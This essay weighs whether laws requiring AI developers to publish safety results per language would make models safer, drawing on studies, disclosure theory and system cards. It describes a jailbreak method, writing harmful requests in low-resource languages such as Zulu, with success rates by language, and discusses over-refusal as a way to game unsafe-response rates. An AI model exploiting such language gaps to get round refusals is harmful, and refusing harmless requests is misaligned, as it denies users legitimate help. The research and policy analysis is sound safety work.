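# Would requiring AI developers to publish safety results for each language make their models safer?

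## How model safety differs between languages, and how publishing a number could change it

Large language models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in reply to text. People use them in many languages. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a bomb, and test how often that training fails. They do most of this work in English. Some models give harmful answers more often in some other languages, so the same product may be less safe for a user in Dhaka than for a user in London.

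One proposed remedy is a reporting rule, which would legally require developers to publish safety results separately for each language. The simplest such per-language safety metric is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. A developer might have to report a rate of 2% in English and 15% in Bengali, but the rule would not forbid the 15%. Like other disclosure mandates (laws that make a seller or firm publish stated information), it relies on how people respond to the published numbers. Whether the Bengali rate would then fall depends partly on why it was high.

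### Why refusals carry over unevenly

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which teaches it languages and facts, including dangerous facts. Safety training comes afterwards. One method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on sample requests paired with the answers the developer wants. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then adjusts the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Before release, staff or contractors also red-team the model, meaning they deliberately attack it, and the developer patches the weaknesses they find with more training or with filters.

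Safety training shifts the model's tendencies on a set of examples, mostly English ones, rather than giving it a rule such as "refuse bomb requests". The developer hopes that these tendencies extend to requests unlike the examples. A request in Zulu is quite unlike them. If pretraining included enough Zulu for the model to follow the request, the model may be able to answer it, even though nobody trained the model to refuse requests in Zulu. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) borrows the term "mismatched generalization" for cases like this, in which a model's ability to answer extends further than its training to refuse.

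Zulu is a low-resource language, one with little digital text and few datasets. Researchers often class Urdu and Javanese as low-resource too, though each has tens of millions of speakers. According to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), the amount of data in a language reflects the history of technology use and access to resources rather than population. By the paper's figures, there are about 7,000 living languages, and around 1,500 have easily available data.

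Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried to find the stage of training at which the gap opens. They gave harmful requests in five high-resource and five low-resource languages to a small version of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Without safety training, 77.4% of the model's answers were harmful in the high-resource languages and 80.4% in the low-resource ones. In Meta's safety-trained version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap widened because safety training reduced harmful answers much more in the high-resource languages.

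Safety training in low-resource languages helped little when Shen and colleagues tried it. They translated a standard set of safety examples into all of their test languages and trained on them. Supervised fine-tuning brought the low-resource rate down only to 70.6%, against 57.4% for the high-resource languages, and reinforcement learning left the low-resource rate at 78.0%, close to where it started. They conclude that the bottleneck is in pretraining, because there is too little text for the model to learn these languages properly. But a fairly small machine translation system produced the Hausa and Kamba examples, so some of the failure may come from bad translations. If their conclusion is right, a developer can't fix a poor Hausa score with a quick round of safety training and would need much more Hausa text.

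### The measurements of 2023 and early 2024

The studies that established the gap tested models that developers have long since replaced, so their figures are out of date. They are still worth knowing in some detail because they produced the first large-scale safety metrics for individual languages, and the difficulties of such measurement were already visible in them.

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks at the time relied on elaborate wording, but Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, would often answer a plain harmful request written in certain languages. They gave the model 520 harmful requests in English and twelve other languages and had people grade the answers. The model answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 7% in Hindi, 13% in Bengali, 43% in Scots Gaelic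 and 53% in Zulu. The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher because it counts a request as answered if the model answered it in *any* of four low-resource languages. That is a fair estimate of how often an attacker who tries several languages could succeed, but it overstates how often the model would answer harmful requests from someone using only Zulu.

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested widely spoken languages instead. Their test set, XSafety, has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages and covers 14 kinds of safety problem, including insults, crime and mental health. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the prompts. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the prompts in English and to 15.9% on average in the other nine languages, with Bengali worst at 37.4%. For Vicuna, a freely available model, the rate was 6.0% in English and 81.6%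 in Bengali. All four models in the study gave more unsafe answers on average outside English. Even a language with a very large number of speakers can be scarce in the training data. Chinese made up 0.13% of the text on which Meta pretrained Llama 2.

In January 2024 Shen and colleagues reported a similar split for GPT-4, with rates of harmful responses of 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones. The model also gave relevant replies less often in low-resource languages, with a rate of only 65% in Kamba compared with at least 98% in each high-resource language.

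Human graders are slow and, for many languages, hard to find, so both Wang's team and Shen's used an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Wang and colleagues translated each answer into English, asked ChatGPT whether it was safe, and had people check 1,400 of the verdicts, of which 88.5% were correct. An error rate of 11.5% is large compared with a result like 1.0%. Changing the judge can also change the results. Wang's team examined 100 answers on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed and found that GPT-4, the more advanced model, was wrong on 76 of them, nearly always because it had called a safe answer unsafe. Peppin and colleagues expect automated judges to be less reliable in low-resource languages, where they would be most needed under a reporting rule.

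In 2026 the gap varies from model to model and sometimes reverses, on the evidence of a study that covered 61 model configurations.

### A research field that works in English

Outside researchers do not routinely measure safety across languages, so a reporting rule could add information that is now missing. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on the safety of large language models (LLMs), published from 2020 to 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, when there were 118 against 35. The share of papers that looked beyond English rose from one in seven to nearly one in four over those years, though the 2020 figure is based on only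 seven papers.

Languages other than English mostly appear in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, alongside some thirty other languages, which reveals little about how safe a model is in Afrikaans. About half of the English-only papers don't state which language they studied, while every paper on another language does. There is a similar gap in what developers publish. Of 24 leading models that came with a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the cards described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

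The survey also contains the best argument for reporting results by language rather than as one overall score. Yong and colleagues reanalysed the XSafety results to compare each model's average with its worst language. ChatGPT had the best average of the four models, but 37.4% of its responses were unsafe in Bengali, its worst language. Google's PaLM-2 did worst in Japanese, where 29.9% were unsafe. A buyer in Bangladesh who saw only the averages would have picked ChatGPT, even though PaLM-2 was safer in Bengali.

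### From a published number to a safer model

Knowing that PaLM-2 did better in Bengali does not by itself make any model safer. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil have spent years on what has to happen in between. They call the technique targeted transparency: a government compels firms to publish standardised facts in order to reduce a particular risk, as opposed to openness for its own sake. After studying eighteen such policies, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, judged them "frequently ineffective or counterproductive", while allowing that some work well. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe the working ones as an "action cycle" in which people use the information and firms respond to that use. For a reporting rule the cycle comes to five links:

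1. The developer publishes a number that is accurate and that readers can compare with other developers' numbers.
2. Someone reads it.
3. The reader does something about it, such as choosing another model.
4. The developer notices, and understands that the number was the reason.
5. The developer improves the model rather than the number.

Safety results are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Yong and colleagues divided harmful answers by all answers. Shen and colleagues left out answers that were nonsense or beside the point and divided by the rest. In the 2023 GPT-4 data, two thirds of the answers in Hmong were unclear. If those answers are counted, the unsafe response rate in Hmong is 29%, about half the Zulu rate. If they are left out, it is 86%, well above Zulu at 76%. Both calculations are defensible, so a developer free to choose between them would have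 reason to report the lower rate. A law could specify the formula, but Weil and colleagues list the lack of an agreed metric among the reasons to look for a different policy tool, along with risks that can't be communicated clearly and agencies that lack the capacity to oversee the system.

People may not read a published figure or act on it because they don't understand it, don't care about it, or have no alternative to switch to. Much of the effect of publishing therefore depends on intermediaries who read disclosures on behalf of others, such as analysts, journalists, regulators and corporate buyers. Weil and colleagues give the examples of private organisations that rank schools and environmental groups that rank polluters, but warn that such groups may have agendas of their own.

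The research cited for the last link concerns hospitals that had to publish some aspects of patient safety but not others. The hospitals could respond in ways that raised the unreported risks or discouraged the admission of high-risk patients. The equivalent problem in a language model is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused every request in Hindi would have an unsafe response rate of zero in Hindi, but it would be useless in that language.

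Not every route to improvement needs all five links. User choice does, and it looks like the weakest route. A Hausa speaker may find that only one or two models handle Hausa passably at all. There is also a kind of harm that user choice cannot reach. When someone in an English-speaking country uses Zulu to extract dangerous instructions, the victims are third parties, and other customers have no reason to leave on that account. (The person looking for instructions might read the published table with interest. Yong and colleagues faced this problem with their own results. They informed OpenAI first, then published, on the ground that bad actors would find the weakness anyway.)

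Corporate and government buyers are better placed than the public to act on the figures. A bank that wants a customer service assistant in Hindi can ask three suppliers for their Hindi figures and set a maximum in the contract, and a supplier that loses the sale will know why. A regulator can use the figures to decide which developer to question, even if no member of the public reads them. A ranking reported in the press can also put pressure on a well-known company at the bottom by embarrassing it, even if hardly any readers act on the coverage.

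Publishing a number could change safety most directly by changing what the developer does internally. A developer that must publish a Swahili number has to build or buy a Swahili test, assign someone to run it, and look at the result. Some problems persist only because nobody has looked. Weil and colleagues report that when the law required chemical companies to disclose toxic pollution, some began to reduce it before the public and the press had responded, and that water agencies behaved similarly when they had to disclose contaminants. This is encouraging for a reporting rule, but the reason for the effect is unclear. Managers may have learned something from their own figures, or they may have expected bad press. If they acted because they expected bad press, the effect would be weaker in languages that no journalist covers.

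A reporting rule also needs political support to last. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, observes that the burden of disclosure falls on a few firms while the benefits are spread over a large public, so the firms tend to dominate later decisions about the rules. Disclosure systems improved where organised users pushed for better information, or where some of the firms stood to gain from it. Food companies that wanted to sell healthier products supported nutrition labels, for example, while workplace hazard reporting had few supporters and improved little. A developer whose models do well in many languages might support a reporting rule, but it is harder to identify organised users who would push for better safety scores in a language such as Guarani.

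### The dispute over disclosure mandates

Some legal scholars think mandated disclosure is a mistake altogether. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) survey research on loan terms, medical consent, contract small print and many other areas, and conclude that disclosure laws regularly fail for reasons inherent in the method. Lawmakers have to pick the right problem and the right facts, firms have to interpret the mandate and assemble the data, and readers have to find the information, understand it and use it well. The chance that all of them succeed is small. Most people also do not want to study for an unfamiliar decision, and every new disclosure competes with existing ones for their limited attention. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

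Supporters of a reporting rule should worry most about the harm it could do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure mandates drive out better regulation because they let lawmakers act without deciding anything difficult. Legislators who require developers to publish safety scores by language may feel they have dealt with the problem, though they have set no standard for any language. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that information most helps the people best equipped to use it. Speakers of low-resource languages would often benefit least.

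Los Angeles County requires restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that the grades seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to clean up. A single letter is easy to understand, but they doubt that many subjects can be reduced to one, or that lawmakers would leave a simple grade unchanged for long.

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with "roughly 85%" of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument and disputes the rest. One of his objections is that even if 80% of readers forget a disclosure, it may still be worthwhile, depending on what the other 20% gain and what the disclosure costs. Among the studies Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, he found none with a comparison of this kind showing that the costs exceed the benefits.

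The deeper objection is that disclosures can have different aims. A static disclosure helps people choose among existing products, while a dynamic disclosure gives sellers a reason to make better ones. Let *s* be a product's true safety and *r* the safety buyers believe it has. A static disclosure succeeds if it moves *r* closer to *s*. A dynamic disclosure succeeds if it moves ∂*r*/∂*s*, the amount by which buyers' belief changes when true safety changes by one unit, closer to 1. If ∂*r*/∂*s* is 0.2 and a developer makes its model ten points safer, buyers will believe it has improved by only two points, so the developer has that much less reason to pay for the improvement. Buyers can be badly wrong about how safe a product is and still be good at noticing changes in its safety. Few car buyers could explain how the government measures fuel economy, but they can see that one figure is higher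 than another.

A reporting rule aims mainly to change the models, so surveys that find readers confused by loan forms or food labels count for less against it than they first appear to. Evidence on whether sellers changed their products matters more, and it is mixed. One study attributed a fall of as much as 20% in hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles to restaurant grades, but a later study of New York, San Diego and several other cities found basically no effect. Cigarettes are a cleaner test because public information about tar and nicotine came and went several times between 1950 and the mid-1960s as the rules changed. Craswell reports that tar and nicotine levels typically fell while the information was available and stopped falling when it was not. A steady shift in public attitudes is unlikely to explain that pattern. Craswell also notes that low-tar cigarettes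 are still dangerous, so the published levels improved far more than smokers' health prospects did.

*TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book based on their argument, takes the view that seems hardest to fault. Bubb finds their critique of conventional disclosure convincing, but considers a presumption against all disclosure the same kind of mistake as blind faith in it, and calls for rigorous tests of which disclosures work. The successful disclosures relied at least partly on outsiders. County inspectors grade the restaurants in Los Angeles, and magazines published many of the early tar figures. Under a reporting rule, a developer would grade its own model unless the law also required third-party verification, in which someone other than the developer checks the reported figure.

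## What has been proposed, and what developers already publish by language

The most detailed proposal for a reporting rule comes from *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024). It would have the European Union require developers to report how well their models perform in each of the EU's 24 official languages, and how easily jailbreaks succeed against them in any language. The rule would apply to what the EU's AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones on the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, would enforce it. Models would not have to reach a minimum score, at least at first.

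Since then, an AI company's research lab, a group of civil society researchers and an industry body have made related requests, and about a dozen companies have signed a voluntary pledge about testing in more languages. At least one developer has published the kind of table a reporting rule would require, but left it out of a later system card.

### Why 24 languages for quality and all of them for safety

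The proposal has two lists of languages because poor writing and unsafe answers harm different people. Poor writing in Latvian mostly harms Latvian speakers. But if a model gives weapons advice in Yoruba, an attacker who speaks no Yoruba can use a translation program to write the request and read the answer. Limiting the safety tests to the EU's official languages would therefore make little sense.

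Nobody can test all 7,000 or so languages, though, and Kanepajs and colleagues point out that people can also blend them into what could be millions of hybrids, which makes complete testing by outsiders infeasible. A workable law would need a list of languages to test, and they don't supply one for safety. The EU's 24 official languages would be a poor substitute, because most of the languages in which earlier studies found the worst results, such as Zulu and Hmong, have no official status there. The official languages also include few speakers of low-resource languages, which the paper defines as those that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By the paper's figures, only 2.2 million people in the EU have a low-resource official language as their mother tongue, compared with more than 400 million for the other official languages.

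Kanepajs and colleagues make a partly legal case for acting in Europe. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, and they argue that models which fall below basic safety standards in some languages could lead to violations. The Charter binds public bodies, so this argument is stronger as a reason for legislation than as the basis for a complaint against a developer. Kanepajs and colleagues also expect the benefits to spread beyond the EU, since developers sell the same models worldwide and other governments often copy EU rules.

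They don't propose a minimum score because they think it is premature to hold developers to a particular benchmark when no authoritative test exists yet. They expect limits to follow once standards settle, as EU rules on disclosing emissions came before tighter carbon limits. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn instead that disclosure drives out real standards. Two examples of disclosure that led to limits can't settle this disagreement, because they leave out the disclosure laws that never did. Anyone who supports a reporting rule mainly as a first step has reason to want the law to include a date for reconsidering minimum scores.

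### A cheap test, and the risk of "checkbox compliance"

Kanepajs and colleagues backed the proposal with an experiment on five models that were current in mid-2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. They drew 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that a nervous model might refuse from an existing English test set. Google Translate put these into the other 23 official languages, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the answers into accepted, rejected and unclear. For each model they then fitted the curve

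*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bx*)))

where *P* is the probability that the model accepts a harmful request and *x* is the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. If *b* is negative, the model gives more harmful answers in languages with less text.

The estimate of *b* was −0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, both highly significant. Assuming natural logarithms, the odds of a harmful answer in a language with a tenth as much text are about 1.4 times as high for GPT-4o and 1.5 times as high for Mistral Large 2. The other three models showed no significant link, and Llama's estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The test could easily have missed a trend in Claude and Gemini, because it used a hundred requests per language and, on the fitted curves, both models accepted only a few percent of harmful requests in any language. None of the five models refused harmless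 requests significantly more often in languages with less text.

A hundred requests per language can show a trend across 24 languages, but that is too few to publish a reliable score for any one of them. If a model's true unsafe response rate in Latvian were 15%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 8% to 22% by chance. Translation also introduces errors. Kanepajs and colleagues looked at 19 "harmful" requests that a model had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation.

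The whole project cost less than about $200 in computing fees. This weakens the objection that a reporting rule would burden developers, since training a leading model cost over $100 million at the time. But it also shows that complying might take little effort. A developer could run the same machine-translated test in every language that Google Translate offers, publish the table and learn almost nothing. Kanepajs and colleagues list "checkbox compliance" without meaningful safety improvements among the limitations of their proposal, along with regulators' limited capacity. They also want outside auditors to have access to more than a model's answers.

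How easily a developer can fix a bad safety score may depend on the language. Experiments by Shen and colleagues suggested that extra safety training would do little for a language such as Hausa. Kanepajs and colleagues cite a more hopeful result from Cohere's research lab, in which just 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the success rate of jailbreaks by more than half. The lab reported results for six high-resource languages, so both findings may be right. If a model already works well in a language, a bad score could be easy to fix, and having to publish it might be enough to make the developer do so.

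### Requests from a developer, civil society and the industry

Cohere researchers Peppin and colleagues (2025) ask for less than Kanepajs and colleagues do. They recommend that policymakers *encourage* developers to report which languages each model supports and how it performs in each. They also recommend an analysis of which languages published safety work covers. Cohere builds models for many languages, so it could gain from such reporting.

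The recommendation depends on the word "supports", which Peppin and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define. Most models' training data includes many languages, whether or not their developers intended it. Mistral, the French developer, claims support for only a handful, yet many people use its models in other languages. If a law required results only for supported languages, a developer could avoid a bad score in Bengali by dropping Bengali from the list, without changing the product. A rule based on actual use, such as a minimum number of users writing in the language, would be harder to avoid, but it would leave out small language communities, whose languages attackers could still use through a translation program.

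Civil society groups put more weight on who does the testing. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that are independent of developers. They say developers who test their own models should periodically publish detailed results and tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved. The group, from digital rights and policy centres in the United States, Europe and India, wrote in April 2026, after a meeting at the AI summit in New Delhi that February. They worry that the testing pledge made at the summit could become a "box-checking exercise", a concern similar to the one in the European proposal.

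Bhatia and colleagues also object to per-language safety metrics as such. A health test translated from English into an Indian language may leave out the questions Indian users have about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most of the West. To check a model that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog, they would write questions that reflect how people in the Philippines encounter reproductive health, including the local barriers to care. A general safety score for Tagalog would be less useful to the clinic that deploys the model. This seems right about clinics, but the objection is weaker against a rule meant to make developers look for large failures, since a model that readily helps with violence in Tagalog is a problem in any setting.

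The advice closest to a reporting rule comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers founded to work on safety. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) covers tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It advises reporting results by language, and where relevant by dialect or script, "rather than collapsed into a single aggregate score". It also advises breaking results down by type of harm, the method used to provoke the answer and how far the graders disagreed.

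Developers can report safety results by language internally without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping high-risk tests private, and asks for new disclosure norms under which developers would be open about methods and "aggregate results" while withholding sensitive items. This caution makes sense for weapons, where a table of weak languages would help attackers choose one. But a developer could follow the advice fully while giving its own safety team a careful breakdown by language and the public a single number. The Forum hasn't asked its members to extend reporting by language to everyday harms such as self-harm or fraud and make the results public.

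The Forum also recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately. Developers often add filters and other safeguards to a model, and nobody yet knows whether weak results outside English come from the model, the filters or both. A law that required one figure per language would have to specify whether the figure was for the model or the product.

### The New Delhi commitments

Governments have so far asked for something looser. At the summit in February 2026, several companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*,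 put the number at thirteen. Neither the list nor the descriptions of the pledge mention a leading Chinese developer.

There are two voluntary commitments. Under the first, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. The second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", concerns the "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. According to The Sunday Guardian, the work includes flexible tools and benchmarks for languages that existing tests neglect.

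So the promise to publish covers usage data, and the promise about languages is to develop better tests. A company could keep both without publishing any safety results for Hindi. "Effectiveness" is also broader than safety, and a developer could reasonably take it to mean whether the model gives good answers. That reading would fit the summit's reduced emphasis on safety. Singh and colleagues count fifteen references to AI safety in the declaration from the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and none in the New Delhi declaration.

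Bhatia and colleagues interpret the second commitment more generously, as a clear though nonbinding requirement that developers test their models in many languages. Even on that reading, developers have no duty to disclose the results.

Follow-up is similarly loose. Companies are to publish their usage data by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but The Asia Group mentions no such deadline for the language tests. It expects progress reports to come through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. A company might answer with a paragraph about multilingual testing and no comparable numbers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track what companies and governments have done about past and future summit commitments. This would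 help, but the coalition can only report what signatories choose to reveal.

### What Anthropic published in April and left out in September

Some of the information a reporting rule would require is already public. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to a limited group of partners for cyberdefence. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests in seven languages, and the card gives separate results for harmful and harmless requests in each language. It also gives the same breakdown for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Anthropic reports the share of harmless responses, so the unsafe response rates here are 100% minus that figure.

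| Language | Unsafe response rate, Mythos Preview | Unsafe response rate, Opus 4.6 | Over-refusal, Mythos Preview | Over-refusal, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.36% | 1.63% | 0.03% | 0.39% |
| Arabic | 2.10% | 0.29% | 0.05% | 1.09% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2.47% | 0.64% | 0.08% | 0.57% |
| French | 2.22% | 0.84% | 0.04% | 0.61% |
| Korean | 1.99% | 0.49% | 0.08% | 0.81% |
| Russian | 2.03% | 0.80% | 0.05% | 0.40% |
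| Hindi | 1.94% | 0.41% | 0.06% | 1.11% |

Anthropic describes the differences between languages as minimal for Mythos Preview, and the best and worst languages are only about half a percentage point apart. The older pattern, in which models were safe in English but unsafe in other languages, does not appear.

Anthropic doesn't discuss the differences between languages in Opus 4.6's results. The model gave unsafe answers about four times as often in English as in Hindi. Arabic and Hindi had the lowest unsafe response rates but also the highest over-refusal rates, nearly three times the English rate, probably because Opus 4.6 was more cautious in those two languages. A reader who saw only the unsafe response rates would conclude that Arabic speakers were getting the best version of the model. The over-refusal rates suggest a tradeoff, although a rate of about 1% is a small downside. This is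 a good argument for requiring developers to publish both numbers together, as Anthropic did here voluntarily.

The table is limited evidence about language gaps. It covers seven widely spoken languages, but not Bengali, in which ChatGPT did so badly in 2023, or any of the African languages from the early studies. Anthropic ran its harder versions of the same tests only in English, and it gives no error bars for individual languages. It also changes the tests between releases, so the overall rates aren't comparable. For Mythos Preview it added questions about illegal drugs, which the model handled badly more than a quarter of the time. Those questions account for almost all of the model's shortfall against Opus 4.6.

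Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, omitted the breakdown by language. For single-turn tests in the same seven languages across 16 policy areas, it gives only rates that pool all seven. Without added instructions, the model gave unsafe answers to 5.33% of harmful requests. On Anthropic's consumer site, where the company adds standing instructions, the rate was 0.47%. Over-refusal was zero without the instructions and 0.34% with them.

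The pooled 5.33% could conceal large differences between languages. If each language had the same number of requests, the rate could be about 5% in every language, or 2% in six and 25% in the seventh. No evidence suggests the second, and the April figures make it unlikely, but only Anthropic, which ran the tests, can rule it out. Outsiders also can't tell whether the standing instructions, which cut the unsafe response rate more than tenfold overall, work as well in Hindi as in English.

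Most readers will see even less than the system card contains. On its Transparency Hub, a page of shorter summaries, Anthropic (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 did on tests such as those for honesty, political even-handedness and elections, but gives no results by language. The company has also replaced Fable 5.1, and its announcement of the newer release, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, refers readers to another system card for test details.

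Other developers have published safety results by language before. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3.1, Meta examined both harmful answers and false refusals in eight high-resource languages and compared the model with competitors, as Kanepajs and colleagues note. Meta's choice of languages was much like Anthropic's, in that both developers tested languages for which data and reviewers were easy to find.

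### Scores for ability are easier to find than scores for safety

A developer can report on many languages without reporting anything about safety. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of the April card, lists a score of 92.67% on MMMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects across 14 languages other than English. The September card has a section on multilingual performance with two such tests. Anthropic also writes there that "Output quality varies by language".

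MMMLU scores show whether a model can answer questions in languages such as Swahili or Bengali, but not whether it refuses the questions it should. The early jailbreaks showed that capability and safety can diverge. If a model improves quickly in Yoruba while its safety training stays in English, it could become more dangerous in Yoruba. A rising capability score in a language with no safety score is therefore a reason to test safety in that language. A reporting rule that accepted "performance by language" without defining it would let developers publish only their capability scores. Kanepajs and colleagues avoid this by asking for capability and jailbreak results separately.

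### Existing transparency law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers to list the languages that a new frontier model supports, but not to publish safety results for each one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach.

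In the EU, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Signatories send their detailed safety reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only when needed to deal with systemic risk. The AI Office could ask for results by language without a new law, but a buyer or journalist could not.

Anthropic's practice suggests that neither the California law nor the EU code requires a public safety result for each language. The company says its compliance framework covers both, and it published the September card after both had taken effect. It had already run the tests, so it would presumably have published the results for each language if either required them. Both also focus on severe risks such as weapons and large cyberattacks. Even if regulators interpreted them as requiring results by language, those results would cover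 severe risks first, and the answers that a distressed teenager gets in Hindi much later or never.

### What a reporting rule would add

At a minimum, a rule would stop developers from dropping the table. Anthropic had the seven sets of results in April and again in September, and nothing obliged it to publish the second. Publishing them takes a developer in that position almost no extra work, and it lets a buyer in Delhi or Seoul see whether a new release has got worse in their language. Craswell's dynamic disclosure also depends on changes over time, which a single table from April can't show.

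A mandate would need more detailed rules to make results comparable between developers. Fable 5.1's unsafe response rate is either 5.33% or 0.47%, depending on whether Anthropic's standing instructions are included, and adding one category of questions changed Mythos Preview's overall result. Two companies could each report honestly and still publish figures that don't show which model is safer in Korean. The law, or a regulator under it, would have to specify the test, the formula and the product version, and update them as models change. Voluntary reporting has not produced a common method. The need for one may be the strongest practical reason for a mandate, but setting it would also be the hardest part for a regulator.

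The largest possible gain is in languages that developers don't test now. The Forum notes that most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, and it suggests full testing for some languages and a basic minimum for the rest. A rule that only required every developer to publish a table like Anthropic's April one would produce more small, similar numbers for languages that already get attention. Lawmakers would have to put Hausa on the list of required languages to get results for it, because a developer free to choose has little reason to pick a language in which it expects a bad score.

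## The ten-language test by government AI institutes

If developers had to publish a safety result for Hausa, that result might be wrong. The best public evidence on how hard it is to get such results right comes from a joint exercise by AI institutes and other government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the exercise, which ran until February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

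The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Both models are now old and are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The institutes cared more about the method than the scores. They took 699 English prompts from three existing tests: 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, 148 on privacy, and 251 on jailbreaking. Most of the jailbreaking prompts are attempts to make the model break an instruction it has just received, such as to keep a password secret. Translating the prompts into the other nine languages produced over 6,000 new ones, though some languages got only part of the set.

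A third model automatically marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and separately as a refusal or not. People fluent in the language then graded the same answers, and their grades replaced the model's where the two differed. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, and some of the prompts were harmless, so the share of unacceptable answers only approximates the rate of unsafe responses.

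### Scores by language

Vij and colleagues call the models A and B and don't say which is which. People accepted 85.1% of Model A's answers on average and 73.7% of Model B's. Every language scored above 80% for Model A and above 60% for Model B, and no language trailed English by more than about 10 to 15 points. The lag was not confined to languages with little data, since Mandarin and Japanese trailed English along with Kiswahili.

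The teams' reports on their own languages are more informative than these averages. In French, both models scored above 90% on the crime, property and privacy questions. The average gap with English was about one point, but the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks. Japanese graders accepted 80% of one model's answers to 400 questions on crime, property and privacy, and 92.5% of the other's. In 21 of 496 pairs of answers in English and Farsi, graders found the English answer acceptable but not the Farsi one. In Kiswahili, the two models were as much as 31 points apart.

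These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the languages, because the Farsi and Cantonese teams translated only part of the question set and left out the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks were the hardest category for the models, so leaving them out raises a language's average. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. When Japan's team ran these prompts itself, the attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

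English did worse than other languages on privacy. Its acceptability was about 8 points below that of the best-scoring language for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B. Comparing English with the best of nine other languages exaggerates the difference, because with 148 prompts per language, one of the nine is likely to score several points higher by luck. But luck would not usually produce a 14-point gap. One English answer included a warning that tracing a person's home from their IP address could be illegal, followed by an outline of how to try.

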